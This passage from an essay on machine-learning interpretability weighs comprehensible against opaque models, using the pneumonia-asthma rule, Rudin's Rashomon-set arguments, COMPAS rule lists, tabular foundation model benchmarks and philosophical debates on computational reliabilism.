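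The story has become the standard argument for understanding a model before use, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) still cites it for that purpose. It is good evidence that an accurate model can contain a harmful pattern. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how many patients the network would have harmed, because the team never used it on patients.

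### Predicting and intervening

The asthma rule predicted well how often patients die when doctors treat them as usual. It was a bad guide to treatment because a hospital deciding how to treat a patient needs to know how often similar patients would die if doctors did something else, such as sending them home. In this table, which uses invented figures, asthma patients die less often only because doctors treat most of them first.

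| Invented figures | Died after treatment at once | Died after a delay | Died, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| No asthma | 36 of 900 (4%) | 1,296 of 8,100 (16%) | 1,332 of 9,000 (14.8%) |

Suppose the records show who had asthma but not how long anyone waited. A model trained on them will predict a 6.5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 14.8% for other patients. Both predictions are correct and will also hold on held-out records, because the same doctors treated those patients in the same way. Yet asthma patients die more often than others, both among patients treated at once and among those who wait. If the hospital trusted the model and made all 1,000 asthma patients wait, about 200 would die instead of 65, assuming that the 100 who had waited before were otherwise like the rest.

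Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Freitas gives a real example from 1910, when Richmond, Virginia, had a higher death rate from tuberculosis than New York, but a lower one among white residents and among non-white residents. Anyone can understand that Richmond's overall death rate was higher, but they would have no reason to suspect the reversal unless they thought to ask who lived in each city.

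The pneumonia researchers knew about this problem. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) had already listed the same assumption as a limitation of the rule learner. The ideal test would assign patients to home or hospital at random, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some very ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead giving the model's advice to a random selection of doctors and comparing how their patients fared.

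They could see this weakness without reading any model, because they knew that all the records came from hospital patients. The asthma rule identified a specific group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false, which is much more useful to a doctor than a general warning.

The 2005 study included patients treated at home, but it still relied on the assumption that the hospital patients its network selected for home care would have done equally well there. The network recommended home care for 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom only five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. But doctors had treated only 280 of the 686 at home, so at least 114 of the 394 had been in hospital. On that assumption, Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's recommendations could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year. They stated the assumption openly and argued that it was more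 reasonable because the network selected only patients at very low risk. That may be right, but testing the network on more records of the same kind could not confirm it.

### Whether readers notice mistakes

The argument also depends on people noticing a fault when they can see the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The workers estimated the prices of Manhattan apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some could see the model's formula. The formula used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight.

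The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result. People who saw the two-fact formula understood it, since they were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they were no better at seeing where it went wrong.

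In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. The fourth, with 800 people, tested whether the formula had been distracting people. Half of the participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the price less than the others did, but with the message there was no significant difference. The formula seems to have distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

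These participants were laypeople with little at stake, and doctors might do better with a medical model. They also judged one apartment at a time, whereas the pneumonia team studied whole models before using any of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did something similar when they designed the experiments. They saw from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms and chose the odd apartments accordingly, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. Their results are therefore a good reason not to rely on a busy decision-maker to find faults case by case, but much weaker evidence against a careful review in advance.

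People have found real problems by reviewing patterns before acting on them. When Caruana and colleagues examined the curves of their additive model in 2015, they noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. They also found that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and unmeasured values as zero. The 1990s team also had comprehensible models but had not recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain. Their rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules, so a misleading rule would have been easy to miss.

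The kind of model also affects which faults a reader can find. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several additive models of deaths in intensive care. Only the models built from small trees showed an anomaly in the blood pressure data, because the curves from other methods were too smooth to reveal it. Faults can be even harder to find in an opaque model. In *GAM Changer* (2021), an additive model of the pneumonia data gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger. Two opaque models had the same pattern, but it was harder to detect in them, and all three models were almost equally accurate (0.853, 0.850 and 0.845).

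Newer evidence suggests that people may not need a comprehensible model to find such faults. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in 24 clinical models and let a language model submit cases to them and see the predictions. The language model found the planted flaw in 96% of blinded runs, and a script written for the purpose also found nearly all of the flaws. Giving the language model access to the weights added little for the two neural networks where this was tried. A reviewer could have tested the pneumonia network similarly by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the risks. This seriously weakens the claim that people must be able to read the model itself. However, researchers who plant a flaw already know that it is one, whereas the reviewer of the pneumonia network would still have had to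 realise that a lower risk for asthma was a warning sign.

### Inventing reasons

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and find a plausible reason for a pattern that arose by chance. In the additive model of pneumonia, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might come from retirement, which changes people's activity and health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. Risk fell after 100, and they thought the model had most likely fitted chance variation in a handful of records, though they also mentioned a rare group of people whose genes help them survive into old age. They presented these explanations as guesswork and proposed retraining on other samples to see whether the second jump persisted. But a jump at 62 would have been just as easy to explain, since Americans can first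 claim Social Security retirement benefits at that age.

Even the accepted explanation of the asthma rule is less certain than it sounds. The 46 facts in the records don't include whether a patient went to intensive care, so nobody can check the explanation against them. Other studies have also linked asthma to lower mortality. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among people with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a 35% lower death rate over 28 days, after adjustment for other differences. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that hospital patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death. The sepsis patients were all critically ill, so faster admission to intensive care seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in their death rates.

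Hospitals may admit people with asthma when they are less ill, or something about asthma or its treatment may protect them. If something does protect them, the rule was less mistaken than the doctors thought. The doctors were still right not to use the rule to send asthma patients home, because patients would have died if it had been wrong.

In the 2026 audit, the language model also listed relationships in the clinical models that it labelled as unexpected, and about one in nine held in later patients. This was twice the rate for pairs of facts picked at random, but a doctor who thought of a convincing reason for every one would have been wrong about eight in nine. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested popular methods for working out what a model has learned. The interpretations were often unstable, and less stable than the model's predictions.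 More accurate models did not have more stable interpretations, so a model's accuracy is no reason to trust an interpretation of it.

Prior knowledge can also lead readers to reject true patterns. Freitas points out that surprises are harder to discover if patterns have to agree with what people already believe. In one set of car accident records, people who wore seat belts generally escaped injury, but a program found an exception for children. A reader who was sure that belts protect everyone might have deleted that exception. Freitas also describes medical rules that were right only 40 to 60% of the time, but that senior doctors considered new and more accurate than some junior doctors' knowledge. Junior doctors reviewing those rules might well have rejected them.

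### What the reader needs to know

Reading a pattern helps most when the reader knows something relevant that is missing from the data. The instructions for a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) give the classic example of a program that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, because most of its training photographs of wolves showed snow. The study asked people to find and remove such features from image models designed to be comprehensible. People can do this for wolves because they know that a wolf standing on grass is still a wolf, even if they have seen no more photographs than the program has.

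Judging medical patterns usually requires more specialised knowledge. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that unusual behaviour in a model may be either a fault or sound clinical reasoning that the model rarely uses, and that experts often have to inspect it to tell which. The knowledge might also come from another program. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), researchers gave the language model GPT-4 the graphs from the pneumonia model and asked it to look for surprising patterns in the graph for creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

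Even a reader who knows enough to spot a fault may not know how to correct it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing additive models and uses it to remove asthma's effect on predicted pneumonia risk. It calls this change conservative, since asthma arguably ought to raise the risk. But a doctor can't work out from the hospital records how much to raise it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing fact that is closely correlated with asthma and then retraining the model. In the invented figures above, the missing fact is whether the patient had to wait. If the hospital had recorded it, the model could have learned that 20% of asthma patients who wait die, compared with 16% of other patients who wait.

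## Whether comprehensible models predict less accurately

A lender that insists on a comprehensible model may have to accept more mistakes. Suppose it decides 100,000 applications a year, and its best opaque model is right two percentage points more often than its best comprehensible one. With the comprehensible model, the lender would make about 2,000 more wrong decisions a year, by lending to people who default or refusing people who would have repaid. If the two models are equally accurate, the requirement adds only the work of finding the comprehensible one. In the pneumonia project, the best additive model was almost exactly as accurate as the neural network, but researchers have disagreed for 25 years about how typical that is.

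### Breiman's trade-off

Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped create CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, and later invented the random forest, argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that simplicity and accuracy conflict in prediction. He had seen the appeal of a single tree in the late 1970s, when he used one to explain delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges and overheard one of them say he had always known a certain district was slow. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for readability but only a B for prediction.

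A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each on a randomly altered version of the data, and lets them vote. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for readability, since nobody can follow 100 trees at once. He supported the grades with error rates on new cases, including these:

| Data | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
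| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |

He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model. But in his own table, the gap in accuracy between the forest and the tree varies a lot. The forest made about a quarter as many mistakes as the tree on the letters dataset, but almost as many on the diabetes dataset.

### Rudin's reply

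Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the diabetes result is typical for the kind of data that banks, courts and hospitals hold. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018; revised for a journal in 2019), she called it a myth that accuracy and comprehensibility necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about records whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. Once analysts have prepared such data properly, she argues, deep neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

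Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman compared forests with weak examples of comprehensible models. CART chooses the split that looks best at each step instead of searching for the best tree overall, which computers could not do in 1984. Linear models fit straight lines, so they cannot represent how the risk that someone commits another crime falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can represent this with a curve.

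Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had raised a similar objection in his reply to Breiman's 2001 paper. He said his models performed equally well with anything from 27 to 36 facts about a borrower. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Hoadley's case was an exception.

More recent data from the same company, now called FICO, support Hoadley. FICO released the data in 2018 for a competition in explaining opaque models. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report that a comprehensible additive model scored 0.806 on these data, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.801, an eight-layer neural network 0.792 and boosted trees 0.789. Scores varied by about 0.025 between test sets, so these differences are too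 small to matter. A single tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time, as often as the neural network.

### The set of near-best models

Rudin and her colleagues also have a mathematical argument for expecting such results. Let F be all the models an analyst is willing to consider, and let L(f) be the loss of a model f, for example the share of records it gets wrong. If f* is the model with the lowest loss, the set of near-best models is

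R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

With ε = 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. Breiman named it the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set can be large. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear model, and Breiman found that many of the resulting models usually have an error within 1% of the lowest.

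If the set of near-best models is large, it probably contains a simple one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with 100,000 models, of which 1% are near-best. If 526 of the models are simple, and we treat them as a random draw, the chance that none of them is near-best is only about 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are near-best, there must be 5,156 simple ones for the chance to be that low. Simple models are not really a random draw, as Semenova and her co-authors acknowledge, but the calculation is roughly right if they are scattered widely among the complex ones.

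The more general version of the argument assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it, with nearly the same predictions. A neighbourhood around a complex model is then certain to include a simple one if it is wide enough. If the near-best set has room for four neighbourhoods of the minimum width needed, without overlap, it must contain at least four simple models.

One reason to expect the set to be large is noise, which here means that the recorded facts do not determine the outcome. If 25 of every 100 young drivers who have not taken a course cause an accident, and nothing else in the records tells them apart, the best yes-or-no prediction for each of them is "no accident". That prediction will be wrong 25 times in 100, however complex the model is.

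Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the effect in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. With 1,000 test records, an analyst can pin down an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, but one of 30% only to within about 2.8.
2. As a result, models that fit the training records closely do worse on new ones.
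3. Analysts who check on held-out records notice this and switch to a simpler kind of model.
4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction are near-best, so there is a better chance that an even simpler one will do.

They confirmed the last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to four real datasets, the trees that worked best on held-out records were shallower.

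The argument implies that a good simple model is likely to exist, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset, because the guarantee depends on how the models would perform on all future cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as an easy check. If they perform about equally well, the near-best set is probably large. A near-best model may still be less accurate than the best one. The ε in the definition is the accuracy that the bank agrees to give up, and someone has to decide whether one percentage point is small.

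### The COMPAS rule list

The best-known test of Rudin's claim involves COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. By 2018 courts and other agencies had used it to assess more than a million people. It uses 137 facts about a person, and its formula is a trade secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and later arrests for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, which allowed outsiders to compare COMPAS with other models.

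Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules.

They set λ to 0.005, so that an extra rule had to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point. One of the lists that CORELS found for the Broward County data was, in plain words:

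1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Averaged over ten test sets, lists of this kind were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test sets. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but a weaker one against complex models. COMPAS is secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, with random forests and other algorithms trained on the same records, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy among any of them.

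Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in 2018. Moore reproduces their figures in *Data, Algorithms, Fairness, and Justice*. A logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS and 65.2% for a more flexible model that used seven facts. Dressel and Farid also paid 400 online workers to predict from short descriptions of defendants who would be arrested again. The workers were right 62% of the time on average, but Bansak points out in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods* that individual workers ranged from 38% to 80%. Much of that spread could be luck, since each worker judged only 50 defendants.

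All these numbers are low. About 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so predicting "no" for everybody would be right about 52% of the time. When nothing predicts well, the argument from noise would lead us to expect a short list to do as well as anything else.

Accuracy can also hide differences that matter to a court. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and got nearly the same result on the original data but a different one on other data. When predicting arrests for violent crime, COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, while people who got no feedback on their answers were right only 60% of the time. But 11% of those defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so a program that always answered "no" would also have scored 89%.

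Lin and colleagues also looked at how well each method ranked people by risk. In one dataset, the half of offenders whom the participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. The half chosen by an existing checklist included 74%, and the half chosen by a logistic regression with 15 facts included 80%. Extra facts improved the regression's ranking even though they barely changed its accuracy. A rule list that only answers yes or no cannot rank people within each group, so an agency with room for 50 people on a supervision programme might select people less well with one, even if the list is as accurate as the alternatives. The agency could do better without an opaque model, since a logistic regression with 15 facts is still fairly easy to follow.

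Moore gives one comparison in which the more transparent tool does worse. COMPAS scored 0.69 to 0.71 for ranking, and the Public Safety Assessment, a published points system with nine factors, scored 0.64 to 0.66. Moore asks whether the lower score is a result of transparency. It may be, but the two ranges probably describe different groups of defendants, so they are weak evidence either way.

### Images, text, speech and proteins

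Rudin accepts that neural networks are far ahead on images and language, which she explains by the low noise in these problems. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a model can keep getting more accurate as it gets more complex. Rudin and colleagues add that the set of near-best models can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the outcomes exactly.

The columns are also meaningless on their own. A photograph reaches the computer as about a million brightness values, and no useful rule begins "if pixel 40,112 is darker than 0.3". A model has to build concepts such as edges, fur and beaks from those values. People did not choose these concepts and often cannot name them. The same is true of sound waves in speech recognition and of the amino-acid sequences from which programs such as AlphaFold predict a protein's shape. No known comprehensible model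 comes close to the best neural networks at any of these tasks, so a ban on opaque models would give up most of what the technology can do in these areas.

Researchers have made some image models partly comprehensible. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the face, chest and tail resemble those of sparrows in the training images. A birdwatcher can check whether these comparisons are sensible, but can't follow how the network computes similarity. Rudin reports that such networks matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones they were built from.

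### Tabular records since 2025

The evidence on ordinary records has also shifted in favour of opaque models. *TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that ranks methods for data in rows and columns. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings implies how often one competitor would beat the other. The best linear models were rated 919 and the boosted-tree program LightGBM 1,532, which implies that LightGBM would win about 97% of the time. So logistic regression's tie with the neural network on the FICO data is not typical of the benchmark. Rudin would object, fairly, that linear models are the weakest comprehensible competitors.

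Additive models and their relatives do much better. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the explainable boosting machine, a modern version of the additive model from the pneumonia project, is competitive with random forests and the boosted-tree program XGBoost on several standard datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network whose learned features are designed to be readable by people. The network matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others.

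But neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of other tables, many of them artificial, have now replaced boosted trees as the leading method. A bank, for example, can give such a network its past loans along with new applications and get predictions without the usual training. *TabTune* (2025) puts the networks' typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested one of them, TabPFN, on 49 datasets and found an average score of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. In the November 2026 rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), which cover 99 methods on the TabArena datasets, a newer pretrained model, Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6% of its comparisons.

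These models are extremely opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers still understand very little about how the models make predictions, although its own experiments found some recognisable structure inside them.

The result that most challenges Rudin's view comes from lending, where she expects simple models to predict as well as any. She wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a later version, TabPFN-3, against CatBoost, the strongest of the boosted-tree programs, at predicting who would default. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better on 13 of 14 datasets. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. TabPFN-3's advantage therefore seems real, though it may be small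 on each dataset.

If good comprehensible models roughly match boosted trees, and pretrained models beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 points, then requiring comprehensibility now probably lowers accuracy by a few percentage points on many kinds of records. This estimate is rough because the comparisons used different datasets. For very noisy outcomes such as new arrests, the loss may still be close to zero. Rudin's argument that a good simple model often exists remains sound, but it does not show that the best opaque model is never better.

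### The cost of finding and keeping a simple model

Even when a good simple model exists, somebody has to find it. Angelino and colleagues gave CORELS about 122 possible conditions for the Broward County data, which can form about 25 billion ordered lists of five. CORELS avoids trying them all. It calculates the lowest error that any extension of a partial list could reach, and drops the partial list if it has already found a better complete one. It usually finds the best list in seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no other list is better, but larger problems can be much harder.

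Comprehensible models probably take more of people's time to build. Rudin says that building one requires expertise in the subject as well as in computing, and that many organisations have no analysts with the training. One of her medical collaborators spent months trying to construct a points system by hand. Rudin and colleagues also report that users are rarely satisfied with the first comprehensible model they see, because they can see what is wrong with it. Their remedy is to compute all the near-best models of a simple kind and let users choose among them. One program that does this displayed the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data.

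*TabPFN-3* (2026) lists a training time of about five seconds per 1,000 records for the standard version of its model, and an hour or more for some older neural networks. A lender with no specialists can now get an accurate opaque model almost immediately, so building a comprehensible one seems like more effort by comparison than it did in 2018.

Simple models can also change when analysts retrain them. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3% of the records could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. CORELS was steadier, but its lists also varied with the training records. On seven of ten training sets, it typically returned a list that predicts no arrest for a 24-year-old with two prior offences. On the other three, it typically added a rule that predicts an arrest for the same person. The lists are about equally accurate, so a court can't choose between them on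 accuracy, but the choice matters a great deal to the 24-year-old. Opaque models have the same problem, and with them it is harder to see which people a new version treats differently.

Comprehensible models can improve accuracy by helping people find errors in the data. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. The algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came after engineers read the simple models and pointed out errors in the records, which the team then corrected. Benchmarks cannot measure this benefit because their datasets are fixed.

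Before choosing a model, an organisation can measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a comprehensible one. Rudin and colleagues recommend training opaque models first to see what accuracy is possible, and then trying to match it with a comprehensible model. A lender that finds a gap of 0.2 percentage points has little reason to use the opaque model. If the gap is three points, the lender has to weigh 3,000 extra mistakes in every 100,000 decisions against the faults that people might catch by reading the comprehensible model.

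## The argument that tested reliability is enough

Some philosophers would tell a lender with a more accurate opaque model to use it, as long as good tests show that it works. They reason like this:

1. An action is justified if people have good reason to expect better results from it than from the alternatives.
2. Tests can supply this reason even if nobody understands the pattern behind the action.
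3. If people always had to understand a pattern before acting on it, they would have to give up some of the actions with the best results.
4. So there should be no general requirement to understand a pattern first.

The argument only rules out a blanket requirement. Someone could accept all four steps and still want people to understand the patterns that courts or hospitals use.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

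Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the argument to medicine in 2019. Aspirin relieved patients' pain for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for more than half a century, though London noted that doctors were still unsure why it works.

Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting explanations. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. London concluded that in medicine, careful test results often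 deserve more trust than the theories behind the treatments. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that simplicity benefits patients in other ways.

The comparison with lithium is imperfect, though. A doctor who prescribes it may not know why it works, but she can see exactly which patients her rule covers. If an opaque model recommends a treatment, she doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. London's comparison with doctors' own judgement is closer. An experienced doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient's age, sex and other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested, and often can't say how she weighed these factors.

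In reply to the story about asthma and pneumonia, London also argues that the model was right about deaths under usual care, so a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed extra care. But nobody had tested it as a guide to who could safely stay at home. London wants regulators to approve each model for specific uses, as they approve drugs for specific illnesses, after comparing it with current practice. A trial of the pneumonia model would probably have exposed the asthma rule, but some patients might have died in the process. The pneumonia team found it by reading a list of rules, which put no one at risk.

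### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two birdwatchers who both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice was guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even if she can't explain how she recognised the bird. Smart and colleagues think people already treat machine learning this way. They rely on programs that usually give the right answer, even though nobody can explain them.

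Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, developed a version of this argument for medicine called computational reliabilism. They argue that if a reliable program classifies a mole as a melanoma, a doctor is justified in believing the result without knowing how the program works. They doubt that a second program could help by showing how the first one works, because the doctor would then have to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This objection applies to explanations added afterwards, but not to a short rule list, which a doctor can read without another program.

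The theory requires more than a high score on held-out records. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, compares algorithms to microscopes. Biologists trust a microscope because its design follows the laws of optics, because they know roughly what they should see through it, and because other scientists can accept or reject what they report. For an algorithm, Durán wants evidence of technical performance, sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers. *Reliability* here means a general tendency to give true answers, which a good track record may not establish. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, says an algorithm can be reliable despite low predictive accuracy if its results are scientifically valid overall.

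Durán's example of an accurate but unreliable program is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them showing people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 out of 1, where guessing scores 0.5. To check that it had not just memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and it was right only 48% of the time. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

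Durán thinks that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because a network classified their photograph that way, however accurate the network is. Researchers can get high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully, and astronomers predicted the planets' movements well with Ptolemy's model, even though it wrongly had the Sun circling the Earth. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington suspected that the network had learned to detect smiles, since the photographs of non-criminals came from the internet, where people tend to post flattering pictures.

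This example makes computational reliabilism more plausible, but also less of an alternative to understanding. Critics could reject the network without studying its weights, but they still had to understand the subject and the data, in this case something about crime and about where the photographs came from.

Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. A program may correctly report that a 90-year-old's tumour is malignant, but whether to operate depends on what the patient wants from the time she has left. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments convincing but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between belief and action. Smart and colleagues would address the gap with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the program's outputs. These points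 show that expecting better results, which is all the first premise requires, involves judging which results are better, but they don't show that the doctor has to understand the program.

### What people want comprehensibility for

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that the debate has mistaken a means for an end, because people usually want to understand an algorithm in order to achieve something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve it. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can check, without knowing how its model works, whether the model refuses women more often than men who are equally likely to repay.

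Krishnan also points out that a description of what happens inside a network may not justify its output. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes the comparison with someone who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons are firing. This is a good objection to demanding to see every weight in a network. It is less convincing against demanding a comprehensible model, because "you have missed two payments this year" can both explain how a rule produced its output and give a reason for refusing a loan.

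Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that whether a decision needs an explanation should depend on its potential harm, not on the tool used to make it. A bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant an explanation, whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. Requiring all AI to be explicable would burden many harmless uses, such as sorting post.

Robbins adds that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that a bank that knows these could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This does not seem to follow, because a bank may know that income and debt are acceptable considerations but need thousands of past loans to work out how much each should count. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. The pneumonia team could see that asthma was a bad reason to send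 a patient home, although they needed data to find out who could safely go.

### Reliable for which people

Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so they sometimes land on pools of oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues use this example to show how a reliable method can fail in new surroundings, and they recommend using a model only on the kinds of cases where it is known to be reliable.

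A model can also fail for some people in the population that researchers tested it on. In these invented figures, a hospital compares its doctors' diagnoses with those of an opaque model:

| Invented figures | Correct diagnoses by doctors | Correct diagnoses by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 patients in the majority | 8,550 (90%) | 9,120 (96%) |
| 500 patients in a minority | 450 (90%) | 380 (76%) |
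| All 10,000 patients | 9,000 (90%) | 9,500 (95%) |

The model makes half as many mistakes as the doctors overall, so a hospital that looked only at the total would adopt it. But the model would misdiagnose 70 more patients in the minority than the doctors do.

Defenders of testing can reply that the hospital should test each group separately. It could then use the model for the majority and the doctors for the minority, which would give 9,570 correct diagnoses, more than either method alone. This works if the hospital knows which groups to check. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient define 1,024 groups, so 10,000 test patients would average fewer than ten per group. Somebody has to decide which groups are worth testing, and reading the model can help, as it did with asthma.

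Schuster and Boge (2025) note in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that nobody has a clear way to judge when test evidence is sufficient, and varied enough, to trust a model. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or for doctors to make good decisions with it. On this view, understanding matters more when a hospital has reason to doubt that its patients resemble those in the tests.

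### Whether a model is like a drug

London's comparison with drugs also depends on how people test models. Regulators usually want randomised trials before they approve a drug, but developers often test a model only on old records. As the asthma rule showed, such records may not reveal whether following the model would help patients.

A drug's effects are also more stable than a model's accuracy. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and it acts on bodies that work in much the same way. A model's weights can stay fixed too, but the accuracy of its predictions may depend on local habits. The asthma rule was accurate only because hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care. If a hospital stopped doing this, the rule would become false, even though neither the model nor the patients' lungs had changed.

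London would reply that hospitals should therefore run better tests. London wanted developers to test models on several sets of records, compare them with standard care in trials that follow new patients, and keep checking them afterwards. Swedish researchers have since run a randomised trial of a program that helps read mammograms, so models can have trials too. Drugs can also become less reliable over time. Antibiotics stop working as bacteria become resistant, so doctors monitor resistance. The comparison with drugs therefore supports acting on opaque models that have been tested as thoroughly as drugs, but gives little support to acting on a model because it did well on last year's records.

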